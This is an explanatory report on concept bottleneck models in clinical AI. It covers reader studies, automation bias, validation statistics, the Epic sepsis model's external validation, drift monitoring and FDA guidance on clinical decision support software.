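In the studies that allow a comparison, the AI's answer alone raised clinicians' accuracy by five or six percentage points, and adding concepts raised it by another one to three. Concepts helped in each comparison, but only the 2025 melanoma study found a statistically clear difference from the answer alone. Letting clinicians correct the concepts added at most one point.

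One reason is that about a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. The rest changed wrong concepts far more often than right ones. Overall, participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts in the emails and 33% of those in the bird pictures, so most errors remained.

In the bird task, people who made at least one correction were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for those who saw only the model's answer, a statistically significant difference. Those who made corrections may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email task. But motivation might matter more in one task than in the other, so the email result doesn't rule it out as the full explanation. The participants who made corrections also rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on whether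 it could outperform a novice. Seeing its mistakes may have made them more careful.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images, and found 51. In several, concept-based explanations were associated with better decisions as well as better ratings, whereas heatmaps and similar methods were more consistently linked to better ratings. The reviewers describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

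### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. US guidance on clinical software also raises it as a concern. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, however, and their error rate may not match that of a real product.

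In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI predictions. They gave written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. These heatmaps could have revealed the bias because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

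| AI support | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The harm from a bad model was much larger than the benefit from a good one.

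A list of concepts might have exposed the bias better than the heatmaps did. A bright heatmap patch over the lower lung can mean many things, so the doctor has to supply the reason herself. Chanda and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that if she finds a real abnormality there, she will assume the model used it. A concept is more specific, so she can check it against the X-ray. If a biased model has to output "fluid in the lung: 0.9" to justify diagnosing pneumonia in an 80-year-old, a doctor who sees a clear X-ray can reject that score. This check fails if the bias reaches the diagnosis through leakage or a side channel.

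A plausible list can also make automation bias worse. Suppose the doctor of the invented sepsis patient checks "circulatory failure: 0.9" and "kidney dysfunction: 0.8" and finds both correct. She may then accept the incorrect "infection: 0.3" without checking it. The list also draws her attention to these three findings and away from anything it omits. However, it can also help her notice an error, because a positive blood culture clearly contradicts an infection estimate of 0.3 but not a sepsis estimate of 39% shown alone.

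The experiments do not show which effect is stronger. When the model misjudged an email in Bogani and colleagues' study, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This substantial reduction in automation bias was only just statistically significant, and the bird task showed no such clear benefit. By contrast, clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study agreed slightly more often with the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those, reliance was still sometimes excessive or biased, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

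How a hospital introduces the concepts may therefore matter as much as the concepts themselves. A doctor who records her own findings before seeing the model's cannot have copied them from the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, which average accuracy does not show.

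### Should explanation be a condition of use?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. If a readable model performs as well, there is little reason to use an opaque one for a decision that could seriously harm someone.

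In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation, and that insisting on readable models could deprive patients of more accurate diagnoses. He points out that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Theories about why a treatment should work have also led doctors to use treatments that did not work.

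In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining the weaknesses of existing methods. They argue that post-hoc explanations cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient and may give doctors false reassurance. They recommend thorough validation instead, although they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

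Rudin and Ghassemi's group both distrust post-hoc explanations for individual patients, but they differ over the remedy. A concept bottleneck model only partly meets Rudin's standard, because its concept predictor is still opaque. The melanoma models give mixed evidence on whether readability reduces accuracy. The strict bottleneck of 2024 had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a standard network. A year later the researchers abandoned the strict design to improve accuracy, because it could not learn from images without labelled findings.

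London's comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because aspirin acts on the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a diagnostic model may depend on local scanners or testing habits. Ali and colleagues' lung model, for example, was much less accurate on scans from another dataset. Validation measures a model's average performance on the patients in the study, but a doctor has to decide whether to believe its result for the patient in front of her. Chanda and colleagues (2024) make a related point in reply to Ghassemi's group. They agree that validation is important, but argue that clinicians also need explanations they can check if their trust is to be justified.

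That reply depends on doctors noticing when the model is wrong, and the reader studies give little evidence that explanations help them do so. Without such evidence, an explanation cannot make up for weak validation, and requiring one could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate model for an unproven benefit. If two models are equally accurate on the hospital's own patients, Rudin's argument is persuasive and the readable one is the better choice, because its mistakes are easier to trace afterwards. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the hospital should compare how well its doctors diagnose with each model, including in cases where the model is wrong.

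## What would show that such a model is fit for patients?

A model that helps doctors with a fixed set of cases may still fail on their own wards, where the patients, equipment and records are different. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, set out what evidence medical software needs in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). Its framework consists of three questions:

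- **Valid clinical association:** is the software's output linked to the condition?
- **Analytical validation:** does the software turn its input data into accurate and repeatable output?
- **Clinical validation:** does using that output achieve its purpose in the intended patients?

The framework is not a regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its own version in January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). European Commission guidance on clinical evidence for software takes IMDRF's ideas into account. The framework's questions are useful whatever their legal status, and the developer of a concept bottleneck model can ask each of them about the concepts, the label predictor and the whole model.

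| | Linked to the condition? | Computed correctly? | Achieves its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Do guidelines connect the finding with the disease? | Do the estimates match experts' ratings? | Do doctors notice and correct wrong estimates? |
| Label predictor | Do the weights fit medical knowledge? | Does the program give the right total for test cases? | Is it accurate in the intended patients when the concepts are right? |
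| Whole model | Does the training label describe the disease that doctors want to detect? | Does the same record always give the same result? | Do patients get better care? |

### Is each finding linked to the disease?

Developers can often use guidelines and published studies to show that a concept is associated with the diagnosis. This is easy for bone spurs, which are part of the definition of the arthritis grade. IMDRF distinguishes such well-established associations from novel ones, for which developers may need new analyses or trials. The unnamed concepts that Wang and colleagues' skin model learned, "C1" and "C2", are even harder to validate because no guideline describes them.

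If evidence is missing, one of IMDRF's suggestions is to narrow the intended use to what the available evidence supports. For example, developers could offer the ARDS model only for labelling old records.

### Are the concept estimates accurate?

At least two experts should rate each finding without seeing the model's estimates or each other's answers. Their agreement shows how well anyone can judge the finding. A common measure is kappa:

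κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each judge that 30 of 100 patients have an infection, and they agree on 86 patients. If each had said "yes" to a random 30%, they would be expected to agree on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so their kappa is (0.86 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.67. If the model also says "yes" for 30 patients and agrees with each doctor on 84, its kappa with each doctor is 0.62, almost as good as theirs. A kappa of 0.62 would be disappointing if the doctors' own kappa were 0.95.

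Each concept also needs a calibration check. Among patients with an infection estimate near 0.3, about 30% should have an infection. If half of them do, the invented sepsis patient's estimate should have been 0.5, which would raise her probability of sepsis from 0.39 to 0.54. A developer who recalibrates a concept must also recheck the label predictor. If the predictor was trained on the low estimates, its weights may already compensate for them, and recalibration would correct the same error twice.

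A model that ranks patients well by risk can still be poorly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a test of two versions of a model on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. Their AUCs were 0.80 and 0.84, but sepsis was 40% to 50% more common than the two versions predicted.

An average can also hide errors in one group of patients. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a normal creatinine result despite failing kidneys. Suppose the model detects kidney dysfunction in 76 of 80 non-frail patients who have it (95%) but only 12 of 20 frail ones (60%). Its overall detection rate is 88%, which looks acceptable. A developer should therefore report each concept's errors by age, sex, ethnicity and any condition that affects the measurement.

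In the ARDS study, Narain and colleagues replaced missing values with the median, in both the inputs and the concept values that the model had to predict. When a concept value is missing, an estimate near the median counts as accurate even though nobody knows the true value. Researchers should measure concept accuracy only in patients whose true concept values were recorded, and report separate results for those who lacked an important input such as creatinine.

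The label predictor is easier to test because it has few inputs. Three yes/no concepts have eight combinations, and a clinician can review the output for all of them. In the invented model, she would soon notice that it gives a 27% probability of sepsis without an infection. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a developer would have to choose the extreme and the most common ones for review.

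### How certain is a recall of 0.95?

In the ARDS study's small unseen group, the model with note findings detected 20 of the 21 patients with ARDS, a recall of 0.95. With so few patients, luck could have changed this figure considerably. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 0.86 to 1.04, and a recall above 1 is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small groups and for proportions near 0 or 1:

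[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 20/21, n is 21 and z is 1.96. The calculation goes as follows:

- z²/n = 3.84/21 = 0.183, so the divisor is 1.183.
- The centre is (0.952 + 0.091)/1.183 = 0.882.
- The square root is √(0.00216 + 0.00218) = 0.0659, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0659/1.183 = 0.109.
- The interval is 0.882 ± 0.109, or about 0.77 to 0.99.

The model could therefore be missing anywhere from one in a hundred cases to almost one in four. With ten times as many patients and the same recall, the interval would be 0.91 to 0.97.

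The basic model found 12 of the 21 patients with ARDS (interval 0.37 to 0.76). This interval doesn't overlap with the extended model's, so the notes probably improved recall, though by an uncertain amount. The extended model correctly ruled out ARDS in 20 of the 29 patients without it (69%, interval 0.51 to 0.83).

These intervals account only for chance, not for flaws in the study, such as the overlap between the notes the model used and those the expert read. They also do not show how often an alarm would be right elsewhere. In the unseen group, where 42% of patients had ARDS, 69% of alarms were right. On a ward where 5% of patients have it, only 14% of alarms would be right if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

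### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

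Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues also counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, because it could have helped them most. There were 183, or 7% of the patients with sepsis.

The main fault was in the training label. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as having sepsis, and when. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, which usually mean that a doctor already suspects an infection.

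A more readable model would not have fixed this. Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which uses the same kind of weighted sum that makes a label predictor easy to check. A concept bottleneck model trained on the same labels could have predicted the wrong thing even with accurate concepts and sensible weights.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as the University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

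Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's records and uses the SOFA-based definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When both were set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

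Three details of the 2026 study matter for anyone who validates a similar tool:

- **Alert thresholds:** The score that detected 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold.
- **What counts as a prediction:** The AUCs above count each visit once. When the researchers counted every score and asked whether sepsis began within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of high scores were right.
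- **Excluded patients:** Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. The study therefore left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, which had begun before the model could give a usable score. A hospital should count these patients, because the model cannot warn anyone about them.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

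### Testing the whole model at a new hospital

External validation of a concept bottleneck model should include expert ratings of the concepts at the new hospital. The lung and blood-cell studies described earlier did not report concept accuracy on their new images. With expert ratings, a developer can replace the model's concept estimates with the experts' values and recompute the diagnoses. If accuracy recovers, the errors came from the concept predictor. If it doesn't, either the label predictor doesn't suit the new patients or the concept set omits something important for diagnosing them.

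Comparing the model with an unrestricted network, trained on the same raw data and tested on the same patients, shows how much accuracy is lost through the bottleneck. Comparing it with a simple bedside score on those patients shows whether the hospital needs a complex model at all. The answer can differ between tasks. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.93 for sepsis and clearly outperformed three bedside scores. In the Dutch study, the fuller version of the model had an AUC of 0.58 for predicting intensive care or death, while the bedside score NEWS reached 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

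The next step is to run the model silently, computing its results for current patients without showing them to staff. Stored records can make a model look better than it is, because they contain laboratory results that reached the ward late. A silent run reveals such delays while no patient's care depends on the model.

Running a model silently also keeps it from influencing the labels it is judged by. In the 2026 study, the new Epic version was already sending alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the research definition of sepsis. A false alarm can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the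 alerts.

During a concept bottleneck model's silent phase, doctors can record their own findings without being influenced by the model's estimates. These findings provide concept labels for the intended patients.

### Do patients benefit?

Few studies measure how a model affects patients in practice. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found three that measured clinical outcomes in real use. For acute respiratory failure, which includes ARDS, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found only six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

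The sepsis trials are moderately encouraging. In the Thai trial, which randomised groups of patients, 68.4% of those with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff saw the alerts, compared with 60.1% when they did not. In a randomised study of 598 patients at another hospital, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. This study tested the alert and the message together, so the alert alone might have achieved less.

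Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the TREWS alert system in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The study did not randomise how quickly they acted, and staff may respond faster on a quiet ward or to a patient with obvious sepsis. Either could affect survival independently of the model.

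Trials rarely measure deaths because they would need so many patients. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in the 2026 Epic study died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, a trial would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

patients with sepsis in each group, and more if it randomised whole wards.

None of these systems was a concept bottleneck model. A trial of one should compare usual care, the model's diagnosis alone, and the diagnosis with readable concepts that doctors can correct. Without the diagnosis-only group, the trial could show that the tool works but not that the concepts contribute anything.

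### What artificial benchmarks can test

Hospital data are of limited use for this research because nobody knows the true rule that connects the findings to the disease. *Measuring What Matters* describes artificial datasets in which the researchers set the rule. In one, a model must sort pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. A standard network sorted 88% of them correctly. A bottleneck model with the correct list of concepts sorted 84.5% correctly, and 92.0% after a program had corrected every concept.

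The researchers then used a concept list that covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Even with every concept corrected, accuracy was 85.7%. The model was right for 92% of the robots with listed feet but only 77% of the others, so they could trace the lost accuracy to the missing shapes.

The robot experiment also showed that adjusting weights to match expectations can be risky. The researchers forbade a negative weight for "has knees", as an expert plausibly might, although the true weight was negative. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because the model stopped using a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the restriction. A hospital that restricts a label predictor's weights should therefore test the model before and after corrections.

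The other benchmark involves checking Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If each concept has an independent error rate ε, the chance of at least one error among m concepts is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With 27 concepts, an error rate of 1% gives a 24% chance and a rate of 3% gives 56%. In the experiment, blurrier images made each concept a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The same could happen with a diagnosis that requires many criteria to be met at once.

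Such benchmarks help find design faults before anyone pays for expert labels. They can't show whether the concept "kidney dysfunction" is accurate in frail patients, whether a model will stay accurate with a new scanner, or whether a tired doctor will notice an error. The simulated expert in the robot task was 80% accurate on every concept, but real doctors' accuracy is likely to vary between concepts. The researchers warn that good benchmark results are not evidence that a model is safe to use.

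### What a study should report

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. It updates a 22-item list from 2015. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* explains that researchers wrote the 2015 list because published studies often left out basic facts such as the target population or the content of the model. The new version, in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), covers the data source, outcome definition, sample size, missing values, and performance with confidence intervals, including in important patient groups. It also covers fairness, code availability, and what users should do when an input is missing or of poor quality.

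The DECIDE-AI reporting checklist applies to the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe the condition and its current standard of care, the intended patients and users, and where the system would fit in the care pathway. For larger trials, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* lists SPIRIT-AI for reporting the protocol and CONSORT-AI for reporting the results, including how people used the system and where it made errors.

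A study could satisfy these checklists by describing only the final diagnosis. For a concept bottleneck model, researchers should treat each concept as a separate prediction and report who labelled it, how often the label was missing, and how accurate and well calibrated the estimates were. Complete reporting lets readers find a study's flaws, though it doesn't make the study sound. For example, the ARDS paper describes how missing concept values were filled in, so readers can check that step for flaws.

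### Monitoring each concept for drift

A model can become less accurate after its release because patients, equipment or working habits change, which is known as drift. IMDRF encourages manufacturers to monitor their software's performance through its connections to hospitals. Monitoring only the final diagnosis can miss drift in the individual concepts. In the invented sepsis model, kidney dysfunction has a weight of 1 and infection a weight of 3. If a new laboratory method raises the average kidney estimate by 0.15 and a change in charting lowers the average infection estimate by 0.05, the two effects cancel out and the average logit stays the same.

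A hospital should therefore track each concept's average estimate, its missing inputs and the rate at which doctors correct it. Correction rates alone are not enough, since doctors check some patients more carefully than others and may stop checking as they get used to the tool. Experts also need to rate the findings in a small random sample of patients, perhaps every few months. Together, these records help to locate the cause:

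| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A concept's inputs are missing more often | The laboratory or the staff have changed their routine |
| The estimates shift but the experts' ratings do not | The concept predictor has become less accurate |
| The estimates and the experts' ratings shift together | The patients have changed |
| The concepts remain accurate but the diagnoses get worse | The label predictor no longer suits the patients, or a relevant concept is missing |

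Tracking many concepts produces false warnings. If a hospital tests 14 independent concepts each month and each test has a 5% chance of a false warning, the hospital will get at least one in about half of all months. Lowering the chance per concept to 0.36% reduces the monthly chance of any false warning to about 5%, but the hospital will then take longer to notice a small drift. It can reserve the more sensitive setting for concepts with a large effect on the diagnosis, such as infection in the sepsis model.

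## What do US regulators expect a clinician to be able to review?

In the United States, whether a developer must give regulators any of this evidence depends on whether the software is legally a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, which concept bottleneck models are mainly designed to allow. Readable concepts don't help with the other three criteria, which the software must also meet to be exempt.

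### The four legal criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance does not bind developers or the FDA, and a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

| Criterion | What exempt software does | In practice |
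|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Software that measures a nodule on a CT scan fails |
| 2. Medical information | Displays, analyses or prints information used in patient care | A blood test result in the patient's record qualifies |
| 3. Recommendation | Supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgement | A list of options passes, but advice aimed at patients fails |
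| 4. Independent review | Lets the clinician check the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Software for urgent decisions fails |

Medical images include X-rays, pathology slides and skin photographs. A signal is the raw response of a sensor or laboratory instrument, and a pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as an ECG trace. Software that calculates a potassium level from an instrument's electrical response therefore fails the input criterion, while software that reads the finished result, such as 4.0 mmol/L, from the patient's record can pass.

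The two stages of a concept bottleneck model can fall on opposite sides of this boundary. One of the guidance's examples is a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for that program if a clinician reviews and finalises the draft, but it does intend to enforce them if the program also analyses the image to produce the findings.

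By the same reasoning, a label predictor that graded arthritis from a radiologist's findings might be exempt from regulation, but a concept predictor that estimated those findings from the X-ray would not. Exemption would be easier to argue for a label predictor that used the published grading rule than for one that used weights learned from data, because the FDA's example relies on clinical guidelines.

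### What changed from the 2022 version

The criteria come from the law, so they have not changed since 2022. The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or the probability of a condition was a device, as MedTech Dive reported. A specific diagnosis still fails the recommendation criterion. But according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. Developers have less security than they would with an exemption, because the FDA can change its policy without a change in the law.

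Under the guidance, enforcement discretion covers a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not cover a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or one that uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

The FDA has also loosened its definition of medical information. The 2022 definition covered only information that clinicians would normally discuss with each other or with patients. Less familiar information can now qualify if well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines or published studies, support its relevance. This could help a developer who uses an unusual finding as a concept, provided the finding has a known meaning.

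The FDA issued the new version on 6 January without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The agency reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions. The main text now treats urgency as an obstacle to independent review rather than as part of the recommendation criterion. Several examples still cite urgency to explain why software fails both criteria, so the change makes little difference to an alarm.

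### What independent review involves

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the independent-review criterion. The design of a concept bottleneck model satisfies parts of them, but the developer has to supply the rest.

| What the FDA recommends | What a concept bottleneck model shows | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Nothing | All of it, including evidence that the decision is not urgent |
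| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | The concepts, but not the data behind them | A list of the raw inputs, with units and acceptable age |
| Describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language | How the concepts produce the result, if the label predictor is simple | How the concept predictor was trained, on which patients, and how accurate it is in each important group |
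| Show relevant facts about this patient, including what is unknown | The concept estimates and their contributions | A warning about missing, corrupted or unexpected values |

One example in the guidance fails only this criterion. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The decision isn't urgent. But the doctor can't tell which information the program took from the record, or whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate. She also doesn't know how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

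A list of concepts and weights would help with the last of these problems, but it would not show whether the training patients resembled hers. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient. So the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review the evidence behind a recommendation as well as the calculation.

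The guidance calls for an account of "the logic or methods relied upon" at a level of detail that suits the user, and recommends that clinicians understand how the logic applied to the individual patient. It lists AI among the acceptable methods and does not require an interpretable model. A developer might try to satisfy the guidance with a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of SHAP scores. The main advantage a concept bottleneck model could claim is that the factors it displays determined the output, but the guidance sets no test for this.

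The guidance expects clinicians to understand what the information behind a recommendation means. It would be hard to argue that Wang and colleagues' unnamed skin concepts, "C1" and "C2", meet this expectation. A leaky concept, such as a kidney estimate that also encodes the ward, has the same problem, though it is harder to notice.

The FDA wants developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader, so long lists can be a problem. ShifaMind would need to show a short summary of its 160 concepts and make the rest available on request. The agency also says some developers may have to run usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

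Good design helps less when a decision is urgent. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for a critical, time-sensitive recommendation, and says that urgency makes automation bias worse. Besides checking the displayed concepts, a doctor has to think about what the model left out, and she has less time for that when a patient is deteriorating. A developer could still reasonably argue for displaying concepts in an emergency, because a doctor can check three of them in half a minute.

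### Four invented models

The following models are invented, and all of them display readable concepts with accurate names:

| Model | Inputs | Medical information | Recommendation | Independent review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray | Fails | Fails | Fails | Can pass | Device |
| Warns of deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen saturation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Device |
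| Raises a sepsis alarm from single measurements | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Device |
| Lists possible causes of long-term tiredness | Passes | Passes | Passes | Can pass | May be exempt |

**The X-ray model** estimates findings such as "fluid in the lung" and then diagnoses pneumonia. The closest example in the guidance is a program that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses the severity of disease. That program fails the criteria for inputs, medical information and recommendations. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention, so the program is a device even if clinicians can review its reasoning. The X-ray model would still be a device if it offered several diagnoses. In another example, a program ranks possible diagnoses from the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image. The list meets the recommendation criterion,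 but the program is a device because it analyses an image.

**The hourly model** estimates concepts such as "breathing failure" and alerts a nurse when a patient is getting worse. The FDA's guidance has an almost identical example, which analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate and fails all four criteria. The FDA treats the series of measurements as a pattern, even if the numbers come from the patient's electronic record.

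The boundary between single measurements and a pattern is unclear, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum. A heart attack program that uses a series of troponin blood tests over 24 hours analyses a pattern, but a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests options for intravenous fluids does not. A program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure is a device, but the reasons the FDA gives are its specific output and urgency, not its inputs. Computing a summary such as the slope of a patient's blood pressure over six hours would probably count as analysing a pattern, even though a doctor can easily read the result.

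**The sepsis alarm**, like the model for the invented intensive-care patient, uses one blood pressure, one lactate and one creatinine result. These can all count as medical information, but the guidance classifies software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Removing the alert would probably not change that, since in a similar example, a program that only identifies patients who may be having a heart attack is still a device.

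More accurate concepts would not by themselves exempt a concept bottleneck model from regulation as a device. In one of the FDA's stroke examples, a program uses inputs that include a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The program resembles a label predictor that receives expert-made concepts, but it is still a device because it gives a specific, urgent instruction.

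**The tiredness model** helps a family doctor whose patient has felt exhausted for two months. It uses the patient's symptoms, one set of vital signs and blood tests to estimate concepts such as "iron deficiency" and "underactive thyroid", and lists possible diagnoses. The guidance describes a similar program that lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis). If the program names only one condition because the alternatives are highly improbable, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion. In both cases, the doctor has to review and finalise the result.

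Here, readable concepts could determine whether the model is exempt from regulation, because independent review is the remaining obstacle. The developer would still have to disclose the inputs, training patients and validation results, and flag any missing test. However, such a model may have little need for a concept predictor, because a published threshold could often identify iron deficiency from the blood tests. A concept predictor is more useful with clinical notes, since the FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information and a program has to extract the findings from the text.

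### What the FDA asks of AI devices

If a model is a device, the FDA asks for evidence that it is safe and effective, and readable concepts are only a small part of that evidence. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles call for clear information about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", so they encourage explanation but do not make it a condition of approval.

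In January 2025, the FDA published a draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers the whole life of a product, from data collection and training to validation, labelling and monitoring after release. It also includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of how a model works, what data it was trained on and where it performs poorly. The draft can still change, and the FDA listed the final version among its priorities for the 2026 fiscal year.

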